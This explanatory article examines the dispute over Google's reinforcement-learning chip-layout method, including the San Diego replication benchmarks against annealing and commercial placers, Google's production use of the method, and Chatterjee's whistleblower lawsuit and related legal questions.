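Because so many of the parties have a stake in the dispute, the most useful evidence is a test that others can rerun. The San Diego team produced a better test of this kind in 2025.

### The updated assessment

Cheng and colleagues repeated their study to answer Google's objections, and a peer-reviewed engineering journal accepted the new study in December 2025. They took the model that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and released, and fine-tuned it on each test case. They kept eight GPUs but raised the number of collectors from 26 to 256 and allowed up to 400 rounds of training, twice the number Google suggests in its instructions. They also added 7nm versions of their three designs, for nine test cases in all.

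They also strengthened annealing by running 80 searches in parallel. The searches paused nine times, and at each pause the program replaced the other layouts with copies of the eight best.

The San Diego team checked that it was running Google's method correctly by trying it on the one 7nm test case Google has published, a version of Ariane. Google's reference run had a proxy cost of 0.787. The team improved on that, with 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with the pre-trained model, so it is hard to argue that it handicapped RL on this design. Annealing still did better, at 0.750, and its estimated wirelength was 14% shorter.

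BlackParrot in 45nm shows how the comparison works. Google's pre-trained model produced a layout with a wirelength cost of 0.066, a density of 0.755 and a congestion of 1.053. The proxy formula gives

0.066 + 0.5 × 0.755 + 0.5 × 1.053 = 0.970

For annealing it gives

0.054 + 0.5 × 0.711 + 0.5 × 0.936 = 0.878

More than half of the difference comes from congestion. The team then used Cadence's software to finish every layout and measure the result. Lower is better for every value in the table.

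| Method | Proxy cost | Wirelength (m) | Power (W) | Worst negative slack (ps) | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's method, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4.82 | 205 | 1,203 |
| Google's method, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4.57 | 230 | 1,487 |
| Annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4.51 | 230 | 3,013 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4.49 | 191 | 868 |
| Cadence's placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4.43 | 144 | 356 |
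| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4.47 | 97 | 322 |

Pre-training cut the wirelength by 31%, so Goldie and colleagues were right that leaving it out had weakened their method. But even with pre-training, every rival method gave shorter wires and lower power.

A lower proxy cost did not make this chip faster. The human layout had the best timing despite having the worst proxy cost, while annealing had the best proxy cost but the worst total slack.

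To see how general the problem was, the team measured 30 layouts of Ariane in 7nm, all with proxy costs below 1.0. The rank correlation between proxy cost and final wirelength was 0.40, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For total slack it was 0.09. With a correlation that low, the layout with the lower proxy cost has the better total slack in about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

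Goldie and colleagues had criticised a similar test in the 2023 study for excluding layouts with high proxy costs, and narrowing the range does tend to lower a correlation. They also argued that a weak proxy can still be useful, as next-word prediction is for training language models. That may be so, but a designer choosing among good layouts needs a score that distinguishes between them.

Computing costs differed greatly. Counting each GPU as ten processors, as the *Nature* authors did, Google's model used

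(8 × 10 + 256) × 64.01 hours ≈ 21,507 CPU-hours

on BlackParrot, compared with 80 × 11.2 = 896 for annealing and fewer than three for Cadence's placer. At the cloud prices the team quotes, that is roughly $2,100 for Google's method and $36 for annealing. The figure for Google's method does not include pre-training. The human experts, from IBM, ETH Zurich and San Diego, needed less than 12 hours per design, far less than the months that the *Nature* paper gave for human work. Production designers may face more demanding requirements than these volunteers did.

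Annealing had a lower proxy cost than Google's pre-trained model in six of the nine test cases and shorter wires in seven. Google's model had the lower proxy cost on all three versions of MemPool, the largest design, which fits annealing's reputation for slowing down as circuits grow. In all nine cases, Cadence's placer produced shorter wires than Google's model, and the human layouts had better total slack.

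Google's method did better against annealing on timing than on other measures. Cheng and colleagues credit it with better total slack in six of nine cases, although their published figures support only five. Either count is weak evidence because slack varies widely between runs. When the team ran annealing ten times on Ariane in 7nm, total slack ranged from 37 to 141 nanoseconds. The main comparison uses the 141, which is worse than the 105 from Google's model, but annealing's average was 94. RL varied even more, with nine runs from scratch ranging from 60 to 355. On other designs, some RL runs failed altogether, even when an identical run had succeeded.

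In 2023, the San Diego team had found that removing the initial locations from physical synthesis made the wires up to 10% longer. Goldie and colleagues called that test contrived because the team had stacked all the components on one spot, which spoiled the clusters. In the new test, on Ariane in 7nm, the layouts made without those locations were about as good and had slightly shorter wires. This supports Google's position that the locations made little practical difference, though the *Nature* paper should still have mentioned them.

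The team also built a test case from four copies of Google's Ariane, with 532 macros, to check the claim about large production blocks. Training from scratch failed, but the pre-trained model succeeded after 189 hours, which is further evidence for pre-training. Annealing took ten hours, and its estimated wirelength was 12% shorter than the pre-trained model's.

The assessment has two important gaps. The San Diego team had no access to the TPU blocks on which Google bases its claims. It also left out DREAMPlace, an academic placer that Google now recommends instead of the force-directed step for positioning the clusters. The team wanted to judge the method in the *Nature* paper, not later combinations of RL with other techniques. At a reviewer's suggestion, it tested DREAMPlace on three designs, but the reviewers later advised leaving those results out of the article, and the team posted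 them separately. The study is therefore strong evidence about the 2021 method but weaker evidence about the system Google uses today.

### Use in Google's chips

Google's best answer to these tests is that its engineers use the method. Goldie and colleagues count ten AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, which Google sent for manufacture in August 2020, 15 in the v5p, sent a year later, and 25 in Trillium, sent in October 2022. Seven more went into Axion, a general-purpose data-centre processor, in 2024. Goldie and colleagues say that the method's lead over human designers grew with each TPU generation. Google DeepMind supports this with a chart of average wirelength reductions compared with layouts by Google's own TPU design team.

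These numbers show that the method produces layouts good enough to manufacture, and that engineers kept choosing it. Markov suggested that Google might be "dogfooding", or using its own product to promote it, perhaps on blocks that do not limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues reply that Google would not risk a multi-billion-dollar project for a research paper, and that they had to work for a long time to win the TPU engineers' trust. Their explanation is more plausible because use of the method grew over three generations, but engineers may still have kept it away from the hardest blocks.

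Adoption cannot show that RL beats annealing or a commercial placer, because Google has not published what those methods would have produced on the same blocks. It also does not isolate the effect of RL, since Markov notes that Google's production process used annealing to adjust the layouts after RL finished. Google pre-trains on blocks from earlier TPUs before laying out newer ones, so the method may work better on TPUs than on the unrelated designs that outsiders can test.

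The chip company MediaTek also says it has extended the method for its most advanced chips. Google reports that this improved power, performance and area, but gives no figures. *Updates Spark Uproar* reported that the magazine had asked Google for public benchmark results and received none. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the magazine that people could not call Google's claims wrong, but that Google could have published such evidence.

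### Replies and research up to 2026

According to Wikipedia, James Larus, the editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, invited Dean and his co-authors in December 2024 to submit a technical response for peer review. As of May 2026, the Wikipedia article listed no independent study confirming the *Nature* results, and no results from Google on the public benchmarks that critics had requested. It also quoted Thomas Andersen, a vice president at Synopsys, as saying that attempts to improve core design algorithms with RL had not "really panned out". Synopsys competes with Google's method, so his view carries limited weight.

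Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), who work on RL placement at Nanjing University and Huawei, argue in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* that RL methods often fall short of expert layouts because their rewards focus on wirelength. They trained a reward model on 50 layouts made with an expert's help, then used it to train a placement agent. On the designs it had learned from, the agent produced layouts comparable to the experts'. They did not test Google's method, but if their result holds on other chips, the weak point in Google's approach may be the proxy cost more than reinforcement learning itself.

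## The lawsuit and the case as an example of suppressed dissent

Chatterjee sued Google in Santa Clara County Superior Court on 6 May 2022, four days after the firing became public (*Chatterjee v. Google*, No. 22CV398683). Bloomberg reported that Google won dismissal of some of his claims. The amended complaint of February 2023 contains two claims, that Google violated section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code and that it fired him in violation of public policy. He asks for a jury trial, lost wages, damages for emotional distress and punitive damages.

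In his lawsuit, Chatterjee alleges that Google punished him through the written warning, the firing and the hostile conditions around them. He says in ten footnotes that he does not claim Google punished him by publishing its own research, breaking its stated principles or refusing to publish Stronger Baselines. He could therefore win everything he asks for without a court deciding that Google was wrong to block the paper, or that annealing beats RL.

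### Why he alleged fraud

Section 1102.5 forbids employers to punish employees for reporting certain information to the government, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of a law or regulation. The report can be part of the employee's normal duties, which matters because Google had assigned Chatterjee to evaluate the layout method. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. According to Wikipedia, a whistleblower's motive is irrelevant under California law, so any personal hostility Chatterjee felt towards Goldie and Mirhoseini would not defeat his claim.

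But section 1102.5 would not have stopped Google from firing Chatterjee if he had told his managers only that the research was wrong, because a company doesn't break the law merely by testing its program against a weak version of annealing. He had to show that he reasonably believed the claims were illegal, and he argues this in three ways.

Chatterjee's best argument concerns the cloud contract of about $120 million with Company S. He feared that the 2020 preprint would push Company S into the deal by making it think it would fall behind without Google's technology. The argument is strong because it involves a specific customer, a sum of money and emails about what to tell the customer. In June 2021, however, he wrote to Pichai that he and Babu had "already shared the gist of our findings" with Company S, with the team's agreement. The disclosure supports his claim that he refused to take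 part in a fraud, but because Company S already knew the gist of the findings, it is harder to argue that the company was still in danger of being deceived when Google fired him.

He also argues that exaggerated claims about chip design could have raised Alphabet's share price, but he doesn't point to any movement in the price. Even the whole cloud contract would have been less than 0.1% of Alphabet's 2020 revenue of about $183 billion. A breakthrough in chip design could have been worth more to investors than one contract, but he gives no estimate.

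The third argument relies on Google's AI Principles, in which the company promises to "uphold high standards of scientific excellence", and on the code of conduct that Alphabet publishes for investors. Chatterjee says the layout team broke these promises by using a flawed experimental procedure and not disclosing it clearly. This is the weakest of his arguments because courts have generally been reluctant to treat such broad aspirations as statements that can defraud investors, and doing so could turn many careless papers from listed companies into securities fraud.

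Chatterjee relied on the weakest argument just before he was dismissed. In February 2022 he told the review committee that publishing would be "the legal thing to do" because it would be consistent with what Google had told shareholders and the public. He cited the AI Principles again on the day of the refusal. The Company S argument applies more directly to the April 2021 warning, which followed his memo and emails about the deal.

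Chatterjee has to prove only that a reasonable person in his position could have believed that fraud took place, not that it did. Kernel's experiments, Goldie's email about Company S and Collins's description of him as "rationally worried" all help him. However, fraud requires deliberate deception, and most of his evidence shows only that the results were weaker than advertised. Goldie and Mirhoseini can cite the blind comparison of May 2020 as a reason they honestly believed in their method.

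Chatterjee compares the *Nature* paper to a drug trial in which five of 11 patients react badly and the researchers report only on the other six. The comparison works if the authors chose their five blocks after seeing which ones turned out well, but he offers no direct evidence of how they chose them.

### What Chatterjee told the investigator

Courtney Laster, who worked in Google's Employee Relations department, signed a court declaration under penalty of perjury in June 2022. In the passage that Goldie and colleagues quote, she said Chatterjee had told a Google investigator that he suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". Chatterjee, also under penalty of perjury, denies saying this. He says that Google's written warning falsely described him as admitting it, and that he had extensive evidence.

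Chatterjee had already complained to Employee Relations in autumn 2021 that the warning misquoted him, so he did not invent the objection for the lawsuit. He had also emailed Laster in February 2021 about "long running concerns about potential fraud", attaching his memo and the managers' replies. She therefore had his reasons in writing, which makes it less likely that he flatly admitted having no evidence. He may have said that he couldn't prove intent, and the investigator may have taken this to mean that he had no evidence at all. Notes or a recording of the interview could settle the matter, but neither side quotes any.

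Goldie and colleagues write that Chatterjee admitted he "had no reason to believe fraud occurred", which goes further than the declaration they quote. According to Laster, Chatterjee did suspect fraud, and people can have reasons for a suspicion that they cannot yet support with evidence.

The disagreement matters because Google said it had warned Chatterjee for "baseless claims of fraud and academic misconduct", along with unprofessional criticism. Bernita Jameson, a senior director in Employee Relations, wrote this in February 2022. Chatterjee says Google has since admitted in a court declaration that it fired him for making such claims to managers.

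Chatterjee and Google could agree on why Google fired him and still disagree about whether it was legal. If his claims were baseless, he had no reasonable cause to make them, so section 1102.5 did not protect him and Google's explanation is a defence. But if he did have reasonable cause, Google has named a protected report as its reason for firing him. Employees who sue for retaliation often struggle to prove the employer's motive, but in that case Google's own explanation would prove it.

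Google has another possible defence under section 1102.6 of the code. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a firing, the employer can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Harassment could be such a reason, and Reuters' *Google faces internal battle over research on AI to speed chip design* (2022) reported that Google fired Chatterjee after colleagues had accused him of harassing behaviour. But Google declined to say why it had fired him, according to the copy of the Reuters report that Inquirer published.

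To use this defence, Google would have to separate harassment from the fraud allegations. That may be difficult, because most of the misconduct described in the known documents consists of accusing colleagues of fraud. Chatterjee believes that Yagnik's request to dismiss him cited those accusations and his breach of the earlier warning. He argues that the warning was illegal, since section 1102.5 bars employers from making rules against protected reports. As evidence of his conduct, he says that his evaluations as a manager were all at least 91% favourable, though they are weak evidence of how he treated people on other teams.

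### The 2023 ruling

Google asked the court to dismiss the remaining claims, calling the case "a disagreement between scientists over the better way to design computer chips" and therefore an internal matter. Judge Frederick Chung rejected this argument in a tentative ruling on 19 July 2023. According to Bloomberg, he wrote that Google wrongly assumed that personnel matters and reports of unlawful conduct are "always mutually exclusive". He found that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim that Google fired him for refusing to take part in an illegal act.

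At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Chung therefore did not decide whether anyone at Google committed fraud, whether Chatterjee had good reason to suspect it, or why Google fired him. Google could contest the tentative ruling at a hearing the next day, before the judge made it final.

According to Wikipedia, the court denied Google's motion, but the article cites news reports about the tentative ruling. That ruling is the last step in the case with a published account. An early 2026 version of the article mentioned no trial, settlement or later dismissal. It did mention "legal proceedings related to public statements about the work", but the only lawsuit it described was Chatterjee's.

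### Comparisons with Gebru and Mitchell

When the firing became public in 2022, journalists could compare it to two earlier departures from Google's AI ethics team. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the team, left in December 2020 after Google asked her to withdraw a research paper, as Kahn reported in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher* (2020). The paper raised ethical concerns about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google insisted that she had resigned. In February 2021 Google fired her former co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had violated its code of conduct and security policies (Fortune, 2021).

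In 2020, Kahn wrote that Gebru's departure had renewed concerns that Google was silencing criticism (*Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*). The New York Times linked Chatterjee to Gebru and Mitchell in the opening sentence of its report, which Slashdot reproduced in *Another Firing Among Google's AI Brain Trust, and More Discord*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google researchers fired after questioning AI* called him the third researcher fired after critiquing the company's AI, and Engadget placed his firing in "a series of high-profile departures". The Slashdot, Becker's and Engadget articles drew on the Times report, so they are not independent evidence of a pattern.

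Gebru's case is the closer parallel. In both disputes, Google did not want its employees to publish a paper and said the work was not good enough. Wired reported that Dean called Gebru's paper subpar and said that she and her co-authors had not followed the approval process. Chatterjee says the *Nature* paper, which Dean co-authored, skipped the usual process too. If he is right, Google applied its rules more strictly to a critical paper than to a flattering one, though Goldie maintains that a revised version of the preprint didn't need full approval. Dean headed the research division throughout, and SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reported his departure in August 2026.

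Gebru and her co-authors wrote about the harm AI systems might do to people, while the paper by Chatterjee's group argued that a chip-layout program performed worse than Google claimed. Gebru's departure also involved a dispute over how the company treated Black employees. At most, the comparison suggests that Google's research managers handled unwelcome papers badly. It isn't evidence that Google fired Chatterjee to hide a danger to the public.

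Markov uses the case to argue for better enforcement of research standards. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, he calls Chatterjee "the internal whistleblower" and says that the fraud allegations "still stand", though no court is known to have upheld or rejected them. Markov, who worked with Chatterjee on Stronger Baselines, also says the *Nature* paper worsened the reproducibility crisis, in which many published findings fail to hold up when others repeat the work. Goldie and colleagues put "whistleblower" in quotation marks and deny any misconduct.

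### Did Google suppress dissent?

The best evidence that Google suppressed dissent is that nobody with authority seems to have examined the fraud allegations. Chatterjee says Yagnik told him in June 2021 that he would not look into possible misconduct by the layout team. In March 2022 Orwant told him that the review committee would not either, and sent him to Employee Relations. That department had already punished him for alleging fraud and, by his account, had not asked about the substance of the allegation. By then he had few people left to take the allegations to except Pichai and Alphabet's board, and Google fired him after he said he would go to them.

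*Nature*'s investigation did not fill this gap. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean have written that the journal found the fraud allegations without merit. But Wikipedia cites a 2006 *Nature* editorial saying that the journal normally leaves fraud investigations to the authors' institutions or funders, and the institution in this case was Google.

In Google's favour, the company engaged with Chatterjee's scientific criticism. It paid for Kernel's experiments, let managers argue about them at length and allowed the reconciliation study. Its committee gave technical reasons for refusing the paper. In November 2021, Employee Relations cleared Chatterjee of breaking company policy, so it did not always side with his accusers. None of this explains why the committee had a chairman who reported up to Dean, a co-author of the disputed paper. To avoid suspicion of bias, Google could have asked outside experts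 to review both papers.

The harassment complaints could also explain the firing without Google having suppressed dissent. Repeated accusations of fraud can be painful and damaging to the people accused, especially if they are false, and an employer has a duty to take harassment complaints seriously. Chatterjee says, on information and belief, that Google did not discipline Le or Bengio for their remarks about him, which he considers less professional than his own. But they had accused him of undermining colleagues, a less serious charge than fraud.

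Another reply is that the other critics kept their jobs. Three more Google employees worked on Stronger Baselines, and Chatterjee does not allege that Google fired any of them. If the company had wanted to get rid of everyone who disagreed with the *Nature* paper, it could have fired them too.

Amir Yazdanbakhsh's experience makes this reply less convincing. In June 2021, he emailed Chatterjee asking him to restore his name to the annealing report. He also asked for protection from his managers and said he had already filed a complaint about earlier retaliation. Chatterjee forwarded the email to his own manager, Rahul Sukthankar, and believes that Dean soon learned of it and that Google never investigated. In April 2022, Yazdanbakhsh was allegedly denied a promotion because of his work on Stronger Baselines.

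If Laudon gave that reason, he might have been applying an ordinary rule that employees should work on what they are assigned. But he was also a co-author of the paper that Yazdanbakhsh was criticising, and should not have made that decision alone. Chatterjee makes this allegation on information and belief. If it is true, a researcher could have kept his job and still suffered for his dissent, and colleagues who saw that might have decided to stay quiet.

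### Newer whistleblower rules

California has since passed a law protecting AI whistleblowers, but it would not have helped Chatterjee. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, took effect in January 2026, almost four years after the firing. It protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's rules for AI developers.

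The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a specified kind of harm, such as help with making biological weapons, and a frontier model, which the act defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Google's layout agent is a specialised program, and a bad layout makes a chip slower or less efficient. The act also forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban doesn't cover exaggerated claims about chip design.

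A former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI makes a more typical safety complaint in a 2026 lawsuit against the company. He says xAI fired him after he repeatedly warned about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks from its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He was worried that a product might harm people, whereas Chatterjee was worried that his employer was misrepresenting its research.

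The federal rules on research misconduct don't cover most company scientists, because they apply only to government-funded research. An employee who believes that a company's self-funded paper is misleading would still have to connect the science to a broken law, as Chatterjee did. This gives critics a reason to allege fraud early, even when they have better evidence of error than of deceit, and the allegation makes it easier for the company to treat a scientific complaint as employee misconduct.
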